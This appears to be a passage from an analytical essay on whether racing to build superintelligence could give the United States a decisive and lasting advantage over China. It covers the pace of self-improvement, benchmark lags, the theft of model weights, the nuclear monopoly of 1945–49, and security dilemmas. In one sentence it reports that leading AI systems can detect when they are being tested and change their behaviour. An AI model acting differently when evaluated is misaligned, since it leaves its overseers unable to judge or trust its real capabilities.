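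Fearon replies that some limits apply to any mind, including the laws of physics. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two lines of attack, no mind can predict the choice, at least until the order goes out. Nor can any mind reliably forecast events that depend on huge numbers of unobservable interactions. Fearon acknowledges that these limits are loose. Although they don't prove that nuclear forces are safe, they show that greater intelligence can't make up for missing information, and defenders can withhold information by hiding, moving and randomising.

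The comparison with gorillas gives a reason not to rule out a disarming strike, but it doesn't make one likely. Anyone who can't judge what a superintelligence could do also can't promise that it will find the submarines. Racing creates real dangers now, so justifying it requires some positive reason to expect a decisive advantage. The comparison is more useful for explaining why a rival might be afraid, because a government may act on a threat it can't rule out.

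Fearon also argues that if an AI could do anything physics allows, racing to build it would make little sense. No system of accountability would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with such power, so the rational policy would be to stop all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. An advocate of the race could reply that this policy is useless if nobody can stop the work, and that their own government would still be the least bad owner.

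Suppose a government does build a superintelligence, and it predicts that a first strike will succeed. No one can test the whole plan, and Fearon thinks it would be very hard to tell whether an AI's forecasts in such a case were better than human ones or badly misleading. Leaders could ask for partial evidence, such as the live position of every enemy submarine. But they would still be risking their cities on the judgement of a system they couldn't fully check, so they would need great confidence that it was both competent and obedient.

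### How sudden the improvement would be

The case for a sudden leap depends on AI systems taking over AI research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that this could widen the gap in capability between the leading system and a rival a few months behind. Suppose the rival stays six months behind. If capabilities double every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If they double every month, it is 64 times as capable.

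Alternatively, AI could change armies and economies gradually, as electricity did, while rivals keep up. Katzke and Futerman cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2023) on this point. They add that several narrower systems, each superhuman in one field, could bring a state similar economic benefits without AGI.

Researchers now have some evidence about how strongly AI speeds up its own development. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when progress would keep accelerating even if outside inputs, such as researchers and computing power, stopped growing. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find better ones, but ideas also tend to get harder to find, which slows progress.

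Their condition, in simplified notation, is *a* + *bc* > 1. Here *a* is the percentage by which the rate of new discoveries rises when existing algorithms become 1% more efficient. The product *bc* is the feedback through AI itself, where *b* is the percentage rise in discoveries when AI becomes 1% more capable and *c* is the percentage rise in capability when algorithms become 1% more efficient. In other industries, *a* is well below 1, so an acceleration would have to come from this feedback. If the sum is below 1, growth gradually slows unless people keep adding inputs.

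Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that each additional point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate by itself. This threshold fits another of their figures, which implies that gaining one point through algorithms alone takes roughly 15% more efficiency. If efficiency rises in proportion to research effort, each point must raise research productivity by about 15% to provide the efficiency needed for the next. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since the launch of coding agents, and that this gain is rising.

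That is below the threshold, but it can still speed up progress a lot. At 9%, each point produces 60% of the next one. If the figures stayed constant, the loop would eventually multiply the effect of an outside input, such as extra researchers, by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5. At 14%, still just below the threshold, the multiplier would be 15. A leader could therefore pull far ahead in capability without the self-sustaining acceleration that economists are looking for.

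The 9% is uncertain because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, several of which Cunningham and colleagues list. Technical workers surveyed by the evaluation group METR put the gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of roughly 4 times. Favaro and Clark (2026) find that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures all show AI becoming more useful for research, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. The figures also measure the total effect of using AI, whereas the model requires the effect of one additional point of capability.

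A shortage of computing power could also weaken the loop. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If testing good ideas still requires large experiments, a million automated researchers may be waiting for computing power much of the time. Researchers have not yet settled how far AI labour can replace experiments.

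Ord examines the most extreme case, in which capability reaches infinity in a finite time. Many models produce this result by assuming that capability improves at a rate of *kA*^*r*, where *A* is capability, *k* is a constant and *r* is greater than 1. He shows that the result depends heavily on the formula. If the rate is *A* log *A* instead, capability grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity in a finite time.

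The time needed to build each generation matters most. Suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would fit into a year. But if nobody can train and test a new model in less than a month, at most twelve generations fit into a year, however much each one improves. Ord expects very fast growth to end when developers can't shorten the cycle any further. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), he said self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he didn't rule one out.

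A military advantage doesn't require infinite growth, so these results don't rule out a leap sudden enough to provide one, but they are a reason not to assume such a leap by default. Evidence from 2026 indicates that self-improvement is already speeding up AI research and may be approaching the point of sustaining its own acceleration, but nobody has shown that it has reached that point or would stay there for long.

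### From better AI to better weapons

Even a very sudden improvement in AI would not immediately strengthen an army. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving AI algorithms, from broad ones that are useful in the rest of the economy. AI systems' narrow capabilities might improve rapidly while their broad ones improve little. A disarming strike requires advances in sensors, materials, manufacturing and military planning, so rapid progress confined to AI research would not be enough.

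Governments must also build and deploy whatever the AI designs. Fearon notes that a brilliant plan for drone swarms still needs factories, supply chains and thousands of small decisions by people and organisations with conflicting interests. The biggest military gains might therefore go to the country that reorganises its defence industry best, which may not be the one with the best AI. Firms have been slow to benefit from AI so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But a government that believed its survival was at stake would move faster, and Aschenbrenner expects robots to do much of the building.

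His own forecast gives some idea of how large a lead would be needed. If AI produces a century of military progress in ten years at a steady pace, a one-year lead is worth about ten years of technology. He says 20 to 30 years of technology separated the American-led coalition from Iraq in 1991, and matching that gap would take a lead of two or three years. A six-month lead would be worth only five years of technology, so for a few months to be decisive, progress would have to be several times faster than he forecasts, and factories would have to keep up.

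Weisiger doubts that a technological lead of this kind would decide a war between advanced armies. A smarter commander can find the best available gamble, but that gamble can still fail. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deception, and if the Allies had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. Opponents also learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. Military AI might have blind spots, especially when new, and an enemy would look for them.

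The advantage from speed is also limited. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple nets. When a weapon gives one side a large advantage, the other side tries to counter it, so the army has to keep replacing it. Weisiger argues that the rate of replacement limits how much an AI-run army can do. He also expects much of the benefit of faster decisions to arrive before AGI, when rivals may have it as well. Fearon guesses that once several states have AGI, better targeting will help defenders more, because attackers have to expose themselves to cross open ground.

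These arguments are strongest for a conventional war between states at similar levels of technology. They apply less clearly to a leader that is decades ahead, since an enemy may not have time to invent countermeasures. Fearon allows that a state might gain a great advantage in conventional war for a time if it could disable an enemy's military communications while protecting its own.

### Superiority and domination

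A state with overwhelming military power would still have to make others do what it wanted. Mateusz points out that the United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far more powerful than its opponents. Weisiger agrees that military weakness was not what stopped it from imposing its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq. He doubts that AI propaganda would solve the problem, because people might come to suspect that the occupier's AI was behind any message favourable to it, and this could harden their resistance.

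Mateusz also gives the example of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose tens to hundreds of inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently resisted attempts at contact. Industrial countries are vastly more powerful, but they have found no morally acceptable way to impose their will on the islanders. He cautions that the cultural gap also matters, and that outsiders have little to gain from the island.

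The example is better evidence about motives than about power. A modern state could kill or remove everyone on North Sentinel very quickly if it were willing to. In Vietnam, the United States held back partly because it feared a wider war with China or the Soviet Union. The Allies fought Germany and Japan without such restraint and imposed new political systems on both, after a war that killed tens of millions of people. It is also easier to disarm a rival than to govern it.

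Superintelligence might also remove some of the constraints that defeated earlier occupiers. Controlling a hostile population takes large numbers of soldiers, police officers and local allies, who can tire, desert or change sides. If the robotic police and mass surveillance that Aschenbrenner fears could replace these people, Afghanistan would be a poor guide to what an occupier could do.

But a democracy could use such methods only by giving up much of what it was trying to defend. A ruthless government could get more out of the same military superiority. The history of failed occupations therefore gives us more reason to doubt that America could spread its values by force than to doubt that an authoritarian winner would be dangerous. Advocates of racing who mainly want to avoid coming second can accept this history and still want to be first.

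How much the loser would suffer depends on whether its nuclear deterrent survived. Goldstein and Salib argue that if it did, the United States could lose the race and still defend its own territory. It would be less able to fight elsewhere, because a nuclear threat is credible only when the stakes are high enough. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and they might not stop a stronger China from expanding in the South China Sea. Fearon compares a serious crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side with weaker conventional forces can still win if it cares more about the outcome.

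## Winning the race and making the lead permanent

Superintelligence would help the United States overpower a rival only if the United States had it first and kept its lead long enough to use it. People who talk about "winning" the race usually claim that the country will build superintelligence before anyone else, know that it has, keep its lead, and be able to turn that lead into a lasting order. Any of these four claims can fail even if the others hold. A state could build superintelligence first and lose its lead to spies within weeks, or it could stay ahead for years but be unwilling to use its lead in any of the ways it found.

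### How far ahead the United States is

The research group Epoch AI, which compiles the Epoch Capabilities Index, finds that American developers have built every leading model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

Most estimates from 2026 compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. The best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so this comparison is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between the two countries. Epoch AI compares them on its index of general capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested their hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later figure for the same kind of skill. The US government's Center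 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on a broad set of benchmarks.

| Source and date | Models that trail | Skills | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
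| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

How far a model is behind the frontier can depend on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind on CAISI's benchmarks but only five months behind on AISI's set of 70 short hacking tasks. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on it than a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking even when new.

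The gap in hacking skills seems to have narrowed and then perhaps widened again. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. But two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large gains in April 2026, and AISI cautioned that its results did not show whether open models would match them. AISI and CAISI later found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was far behind the leading American models at attacking software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

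A lag in months also depends on how the analyst defines it. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models weeks or months apart, so a Chinese model seldom exactly matches the score of an earlier American one. The analyst can compare it with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through all of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model only weeks after OpenAI's o1, which was slightly better, and Mateusz takes this as strong evidence of a small gap. But OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months before R1. Epoch AI's figure for May is ambiguous in a similar way. The gap was 8 points on the index, which would take about seven months, not four, at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

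Public benchmarks may make the followers look better than they are, since developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some services that host open models run them badly, which could exaggerate the gap. All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, which could matter most in a race.

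The United States has a bigger advantage in computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent even more. But China also has much richer technology companies, so this comparison overstates the gap between the countries. Developers with less computing power can't run as many experiments, but they can try to make up for it by hiring experienced researchers or by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

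The US government uses export controls to protect the country's advantage in chips, although it has allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues say the government has relaxed the controls repeatedly, including in this case, and see this as a sign that it is not consistently racing. So far, the large US advantage in chips has produced a lead of months in AI models. Tighter controls might widen that lead, as Amodei hopes. Mateusz thinks China can probably learn to make what it now buys from America's allies, which would leave the United States only a short time to secure its position. He adds that the longer a race lasts, the more its result depends on chance.

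### Stolen models and stolen ideas

A rival can also catch up by stealing the leader's model. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without having trained it. In a RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues list 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing staff to breaking into servers, and define five levels of security. Only the highest level is meant to withstand the most capable states when theft is a top priority for them, and Nevo and colleagues expect developers to need years of further investment to reach it.

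In the more recent *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney doubts that American projects will be secure enough even to hide their technical progress from China. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived, citing an August 2026 interview with the policy researcher Helen Toner.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a leader whose model is stolen has subsidised its rival. The leader pays for the chips, the researchers and all the failed experiments, and the rival gets the result for the cost of the theft. Since experiments use most of a developer's research computing, the rival saves far more than the cost of the final training run. If the leader also took safety risks to save time, it did so partly for the rival's benefit, and the rival may run the stolen model with fewer safeguards.

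Ideas are even harder to protect than weights. A researcher can remember an important algorithm and take it to another employer or country. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union, despite its military secrecy. Isolated computers and close surveillance of staff would help, but they are expensive and might drive away the best researchers. They would probably also concentrate the project in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage.

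Better security also makes a rival more afraid. Katzke and Futerman think a rival may keep pace with the project if it can spy on it, but may decide to attack if it can't. Delaney notes that someone who wants the two countries to deter each other with threats of sabotage might advise against the highest level of security, because each side needs to see what the other is doing.

Theft has limits, though. A thief gets only the current version of the model, which may be out of date within months if the leader is improving quickly. The thief also needs chips to run it. Delaney suggests that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even with identical models. With a tenth as many chips, for example, it could run only about a tenth as many automated researchers. A single theft would therefore shorten the leader's advantage but not necessarily end it, while repeated theft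 could keep the rival close behind indefinitely.

### A race without a finish line

A developer of superintelligence may have no clear moment of success like the first nuclear test in July 1945, which left no doubt that the bomb worked. AI systems improve gradually and unevenly, so a system might far exceed humans at AI research before it can plan a military campaign. Delaney argues that reaching some level a week before China would not make the United States supreme. The US advantage would depend on how much more capable its systems were, and China would probably keep its independence if its own systems were always close behind.

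A government could know it had won only if it knew how capable its own system and the rival's best system were, and whether the difference was enough to overcome the rival's armed forces. It would struggle with all three. In Epoch AI's data for May 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K2.6, scores 152 on the index (uncertainty range 148 to 159), and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159 (156 to 167). The ranges overlap, but some of the error probably affects both models in the same way, which makes the order more certain than the overlap suggests.

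Even a carefully designed test can leave a model's abilities unclear. When a model stalled partway through AISI's simulated attack, AISI couldn't tell from its progress alone whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. The simulated network also had no active defenders, unlike a well-protected network. Rendall and colleagues add that leading AI systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, so a developer may misjudge even its own system.

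This is a problem for any plan to race first and slow down later. Amodei wants democracies to slow down by no more than their lead. If Washington believed it was six months ahead when it was really two months ahead, a four-month pause for safety work would put it two months behind. If it believed it was two months ahead when it was really a year ahead, it would give up ten months of safety work that it had time for. A cautious government would tend to assume the smaller lead, and if both governments did this, each would keep racing because it thought the other was close.

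### A six-month lead under steady and accelerating progress

Advocates can reply that a lead of a few months could still be enough. Delaney notes that a small lead might grow quickly once one country had automated AI research. The leader could then use its systems to hold back rivals' projects and build up its industry and armed forces.

The frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a six-month lead equals 7 points. Suppose instead that the leader's rate of progress doubles every six months, so that it gains 14 points in the next half-year, then 28, then 56. If the rival follows the same path six months later, the leader's advantage grows from 7 points to 14, then 28, then 56.

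| Months from now | Gap with steady progress | Gap with accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 points | 7 points |
| 6 | 7 points | 14 points |
| 12 | 7 points | 28 points |
| 18 | 7 points | 56 points |

The original GPT-4 of March 2023 and GPT-5.5 Pro of April 2026 are 33 points apart. With accelerating progress, the leader's advantage would exceed that within 18 months, even though its initial lead would be barely noticeable.

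The rival still reaches every level six months after the leader does. So if the leader needs a certain ability, such as designing a sensor that finds submarines, it has six months to build and use the sensor before the rival can design one too. Faster progress in AI does not give the leader's factories more time. If the leader's progress levels off after 18 months, the rival catches up six months later. Acceleration helps the leader most where the relative strength of the two systems decides the outcome immediately, as it might in hacking.

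The lag could also change. If the rival had fewer chips, it would probably go through each stage more slowly, and the lead would grow from six months to a year or more. Theft would eliminate the lead, and the rival would gain more from it when a short lead matters more. Copying the leader's weights after 12 months would close a gap of 7 points under steady progress and 28 points under accelerating progress.

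The recent record looks more like the steady case. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on the index became about 90% faster in April 2024, but a one-time increase in speed is not a continuing acceleration. The index also has no natural unit, so a straight line on it doesn't prove that AI is becoming more useful at a constant rate. AI systems already speed up AI research, though nobody has shown that this can sustain an acceleration by itself. A government that races because a lead of months might be enough is therefore betting that the trend will change.

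### The American monopoly on nuclear weapons

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949. That period is the best available evidence of what a democracy does with a lead in a technology that seems decisive.

The nuclear monopoly was valuable. It helped the United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to under 2 million within two years, even though the Soviet Union kept a much larger army in Europe. It also made the American promise to defend Western Europe more credible, which became formal with the founding of NATO in April 1949.

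But the monopoly did little to help the United States coerce the Soviet Union. Stalin installed communist governments across Eastern Europe. In June 1948 he blockaded West Berlin, and President Truman supplied the city by air. Truman also sent B-29s to Britain, the same type of bomber that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but these planes were not equipped to carry atomic weapons.

The United States also tried to negotiate from its position of strength. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international agency would have controlled the world's uranium and nuclear plants, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused. It would have had to stop its programme and accept inspections while the Americans still had their bombs, and it would have lost its veto over any punishment for breaking the rules.

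Some people wanted to use the monopoly more forcefully. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it would not accept international control, and several American officers favoured a preventive attack. The government did not attempt one, for military, moral and political reasons. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. By 1949 it had well over 100, but in May a committee of senior officers concluded that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. NSC-68, a government strategy review from April 1950, rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find it repugnant.

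American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one eight weeks later, on 29 August 1949. The bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed to Moscow. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The country still needed uranium, which it struggled to find, much as a government with stolen model weights would still need chips.

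In some respects this history favours the advocates of racing. The early bombs were too few to be decisive, and superintelligence might be more powerful. The history is also weak evidence of what a different government would have done. Stalin might have used a four-year nuclear monopoly much more aggressively than Truman did, which is a good reason not to have wanted him to get one.

In other respects a leader in AI would have a harder task than the United States had with nuclear weapons. The American government knew it had a monopoly, which lasted four years. The current lead in AI is a matter of months, and nobody can measure it precisely. By the time the United States had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the Soviet Union, in the 1950s, the Soviet Union had them as well. Similarly, if the leader needed a year or two to turn a better AI system into usable military power, a rival could develop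 superintelligence before the leader had a decisive advantage.

### What a leader could do before its rival caught up

Advocates of racing seldom explain how the leader would make its advantage last. Mateusz doubts that they are being vague on purpose to avoid alarming the public with talk of aggression, because people that careful would hardly call in public for a new Manhattan Project. The leader has roughly four options: coerce the rival, disarm it, sabotage its AI projects, or pay it to accept second place.

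Coercion would mean threatening China with some harm unless it stopped developing advanced AI. This is a large demand, since a state that agreed would depend on American goodwill from then on. If China expected to catch up within six months, it could stall and endure the threats until then, and its nuclear weapons would limit what the United States could threaten. Delaney adds that a state might be certain to get its way eventually and still decide that coercion isn't worth it. A confrontation would divert resources from an economy that AI was making much richer, end profitable trade, and might put American cities at risk.

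Disarming China by force would secure the US lead more thoroughly, if it worked. Finding every weapon would be difficult, and Mateusz argues that such an attack would also be the greatest act of aggression the United States had ever committed. He considers the country's past restraint towards Moscow and Pyongyang significant evidence that it would not carry out the attack. That evidence may be weaker for a government that believes China will be able to disarm it in only a few months.

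Sabotage is less violent and would be meant to lengthen the lead. Suppose, with invented figures, that China starts six months behind, that each successful cyberattack delays it by three months, and that the United States carries out one every six months. After two years, China would be 18 months behind.

Mateusz doubts that AI would make such attacks easy. He distinguishes writing the malicious code from the other work an attack requires, such as learning who has access to a building and which machines they use. AI systems have less data to learn this other work from. He was writing in 2025, and the gains in hacking that AISI measured in April 2026 make the code less of an obstacle. But AISI tested attacks on simulated networks, not the months of spying that precede a real operation. China would also have strong reasons to protect its projects, and could attack American ones in return.

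Amodei's 2024 proposal comes closest to a full plan because it combines a threat with an offer to share the benefits of AI. Under the proposal, adversaries would become isolated as more countries joined the coalition of democracies, until they were better off giving up the contest in return for the same benefits. He compared the offer with Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s. The programme shows both the appeal of such an offer and a risk. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using American heavy water.

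China would also have to believe that the offer would last. Delaney finds it hard to imagine any promise that would still bind the United States after it had gained a decisive advantage, because no other country could then punish it for breaking its word. He considers building the promise into the AI itself as a possible solution. The system would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and would prevent anyone from building a successor without the same rule. The United States might not want to limit itself so severely, and China would need some way to check that the AI had the rule.

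The leader's promises become less believable as its advantage grows. An offer is most credible before anyone has won, while the other side can still refuse it and do some harm. A government that wants China's lasting consent would therefore have reason to negotiate early, and the agreement it sought would be close to the one that critics of the race recommend.

Even a settlement with China might not make the new order permanent. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. The leader would then have to watch for secret projects worldwide, including in allied countries and at home, for as long as it wanted to keep its lead.

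## How announcing a race can create a rival

A country's lead also depends on how hard its rival is trying, and a public announcement can change that. Some critics argue that when Americans declare that their country should gain a decisive advantage over China, they give China a reason to seek one too. The argument has five steps:

1. One state announces that it wants a decisive advantage over another.

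2. The second state has to treat this as hostile, because if the plan worked, it would survive only for as long as the first state allowed.

3. It therefore starts a superintelligence programme, or speeds up the one it has.

4. The first state detects this programme and takes it as proof that the rival was racing all along.

5. The first state speeds up in turn, and the race it described now exists.

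Mateusz applies this to the US-China Commission's 2024 recommendation of a "Manhattan Project-like program". He writes that if Congress acted on the recommendation, it might well trigger the arms race it thought it was responding to. He also cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who found that the commission gave no evidence that the Chinese government wanted AGI for a decisive advantage.

The worry predates the current plans. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed the risks of both an actual AI race and talking about AI as a race, including pressure to cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to develop AI that would encourage collaboration. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) likewise warned that the story of an "AI arms race" creates new risks. In June 2026, Cambridge researchers published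 a collection of essays on the subject, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, its contributors think the main danger of calling AI an arms race is that doing so can make it one, even if the description was inaccurate at first.

The third step is the least certain. China might decide that the announcement is meant for an American audience. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company needed billions of dollars in public money to match it. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch, and Chinese analysts could reach the same conclusion about similar claims today. China might also lack the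 chips to respond, or regard superintelligence as a fantasy. An announcement could even discourage China from competing. Amodei hoped in 2024 that a strong coalition of democracies would have that effect. But advocates of racing think China's government considers second place intolerable, and a government with that view is unlikely to give up.

China's 2017 AI plan is one of the clearer examples of a public goal alarming a rival. The plan, published by the State Council that July, aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. China had announced a goal of general leadership, but some Americans came to see it as a bid for dominance. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the moment to the space race, and technology executives began citing Chinese competition when they argued against regulation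 or for military contracts. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though AI was also becoming more useful over those years, so the Chinese plan can't explain the whole increase.

### Defensive motives and an offensive aim

Political scientists call the general problem a security dilemma. Robert Jervis gave the standard account in a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer also make other states less safe, so they respond, and everyone may end up worse off even if nobody wanted to attack. Jervis argued that the severity of the problem depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether other states can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. A fortress on a border alarms the neighbours less than a tank division does, because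 a fortress can't be used to invade them. The danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell the two kinds of preparation apart.

Advocates of racing mostly have a defensive motive. Katzke and Futerman describe them as wanting to keep an adversary from gaining a decisive advantage first, not to expand American territory. But a state with a defensive motive can still have an offensive aim, which here means one it can't achieve while its rival stays secure. A decisive advantage over China is an offensive aim because it would leave China insecure, whereas the United States and China can both have submarines that would survive a surprise attack.

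This makes a declared race worse than the usual security dilemma, in which each side overestimates the other's hostility and might calm down if it understood the other better. If the United States says it wants a decisive advantage, China has reason for alarm even if it understands US intentions correctly. Katzke and Futerman note that Chinese strategists write about "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. A decisive advantage would end that vulnerability for one side only. Even if Americans convinced China that they were acting out of fear, their success would endanger China just as much.

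Most US policy has aimed at a general technological lead, which is less threatening than a decisive strategic advantage. But Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* observes that the Trump administration's 2025 action plan describes AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. Yet according to Transformer, several of Trump's officials don't believe AGI is close, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea "a distraction". The United States may therefore be frightening China with an aim that its own government isn't really pursuing, and so creating a rival without getting any closer to a decisive advantage.

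China would find it hard to check which aim the United States has. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That may be true of a government project in a guarded facility, but American companies now train their most capable models in commercial data centres and sell them to both businesses and the armed forces. Foreign analysts can count chips and measure electricity use, but neither shows what a government intends to do with the finished system, so they have to rely more on what officials and executives say.

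### Whether secrecy would be safer

The commission named its proposal after the Manhattan Project, which the US government kept secret. Most Americans learned of the project only when the US bombed Hiroshima. If publicity provokes rivals, a secret project might seem safer.

The history gives this idea only limited support. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov also noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The Soviet government started a small programme in 1943, but Stalin made the bomb an urgent national priority only in August 1945, after Hiroshima. Mateusz cites the project and the bombings as the cause of the Soviet arsenal, but it would be more exact to say that Soviet leaders already knew about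 the bomb and rushed to build one after they had seen it work.

Secrecy also didn't prevent Americans from racing against a rival that had dropped out. Many of the project's scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war, and German research stayed small. The Allies didn't find convincing evidence of this until late 1944, when the American project was too far along to stop easily. Fear and poor information were enough to start that race without any provocative speeches.

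A secret superintelligence project would probably be harder to hide, given how much electricity, equipment and staff it would need. Secrecy would also require the leading American companies to stop releasing models and their researchers to stop publishing, and someone in Beijing would probably then draw the same conclusion as Flyorov. China would discover a large project late, perhaps close to completion, run by a government that had tried to conceal it. It would have less time to respond, and more reason to assume the worst, than if the project had been announced.

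Secrecy also creates a problem if the United States isn't building superintelligence, because China could not tell whether the United States had no project or had hidden one well. The United States would want to prove that it had no project, and the habits of a secret programme would make that harder.

Governments can also do their AI research openly without claiming that it will lead to dominance. This works best when the claim would be false. A government that wants only a general lead loses little by not talking about victory. If it wants a decisive advantage, keeping quiet about it would only delay its rival's noticing.

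How much an announcement matters depends on what the rival already understands. Katzke and Futerman assume that states know what superintelligence could do. From an American announcement, China would learn about American intentions and, if it didn't already know what superintelligence could do, that there may be something worth racing for. Aschenbrenner evidently believed in 2024 that Chinese leaders didn't yet know, since he warned that they would "wake up" to AGI. His essays may have helped to draw their attention to it.

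### The evidence that China is not racing

The argument about publicity is strongest if China is not already racing for superintelligence. Much of the case that it isn't comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on race rhetoric. In a 2026 book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concludes that the story of China racing to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", a line that Rendall and colleagues quote. In an April 2026 paper, *When the Chips Are Down*, he and three co-authors trace how American technology companies have used the story to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. One of the co-authors drew on that research for the Transformer article, which sets out much of the evidence.

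The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 mentions exploring "development paths" for general AI, which Transformer interprets as a sign that the government hasn't committed to any particular approach. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. These technologies transformed economies over decades, and none gave control of the world to whoever had it first.

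The Chinese government's actions seem to fit its documents. It has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state effort to build AGI by Silicon Valley's favoured methods would require. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke (2025) report no signs of a major investment in a Manhattan-style project. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon, and think current methods are a promising step towards it but probably not enough. They also point to China's new AI safety institutions and its support for open models. If the government thought a lead of a few months would be decisive, it would have a strong reason to stop its best developers from giving their models away.

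A Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo gave a similar account, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*. The expert said that some people in China are interested in AGI, but that this interest does not drive Communist Party policy or most investors' decisions. Chinese technology companies have to sell products to keep growing.

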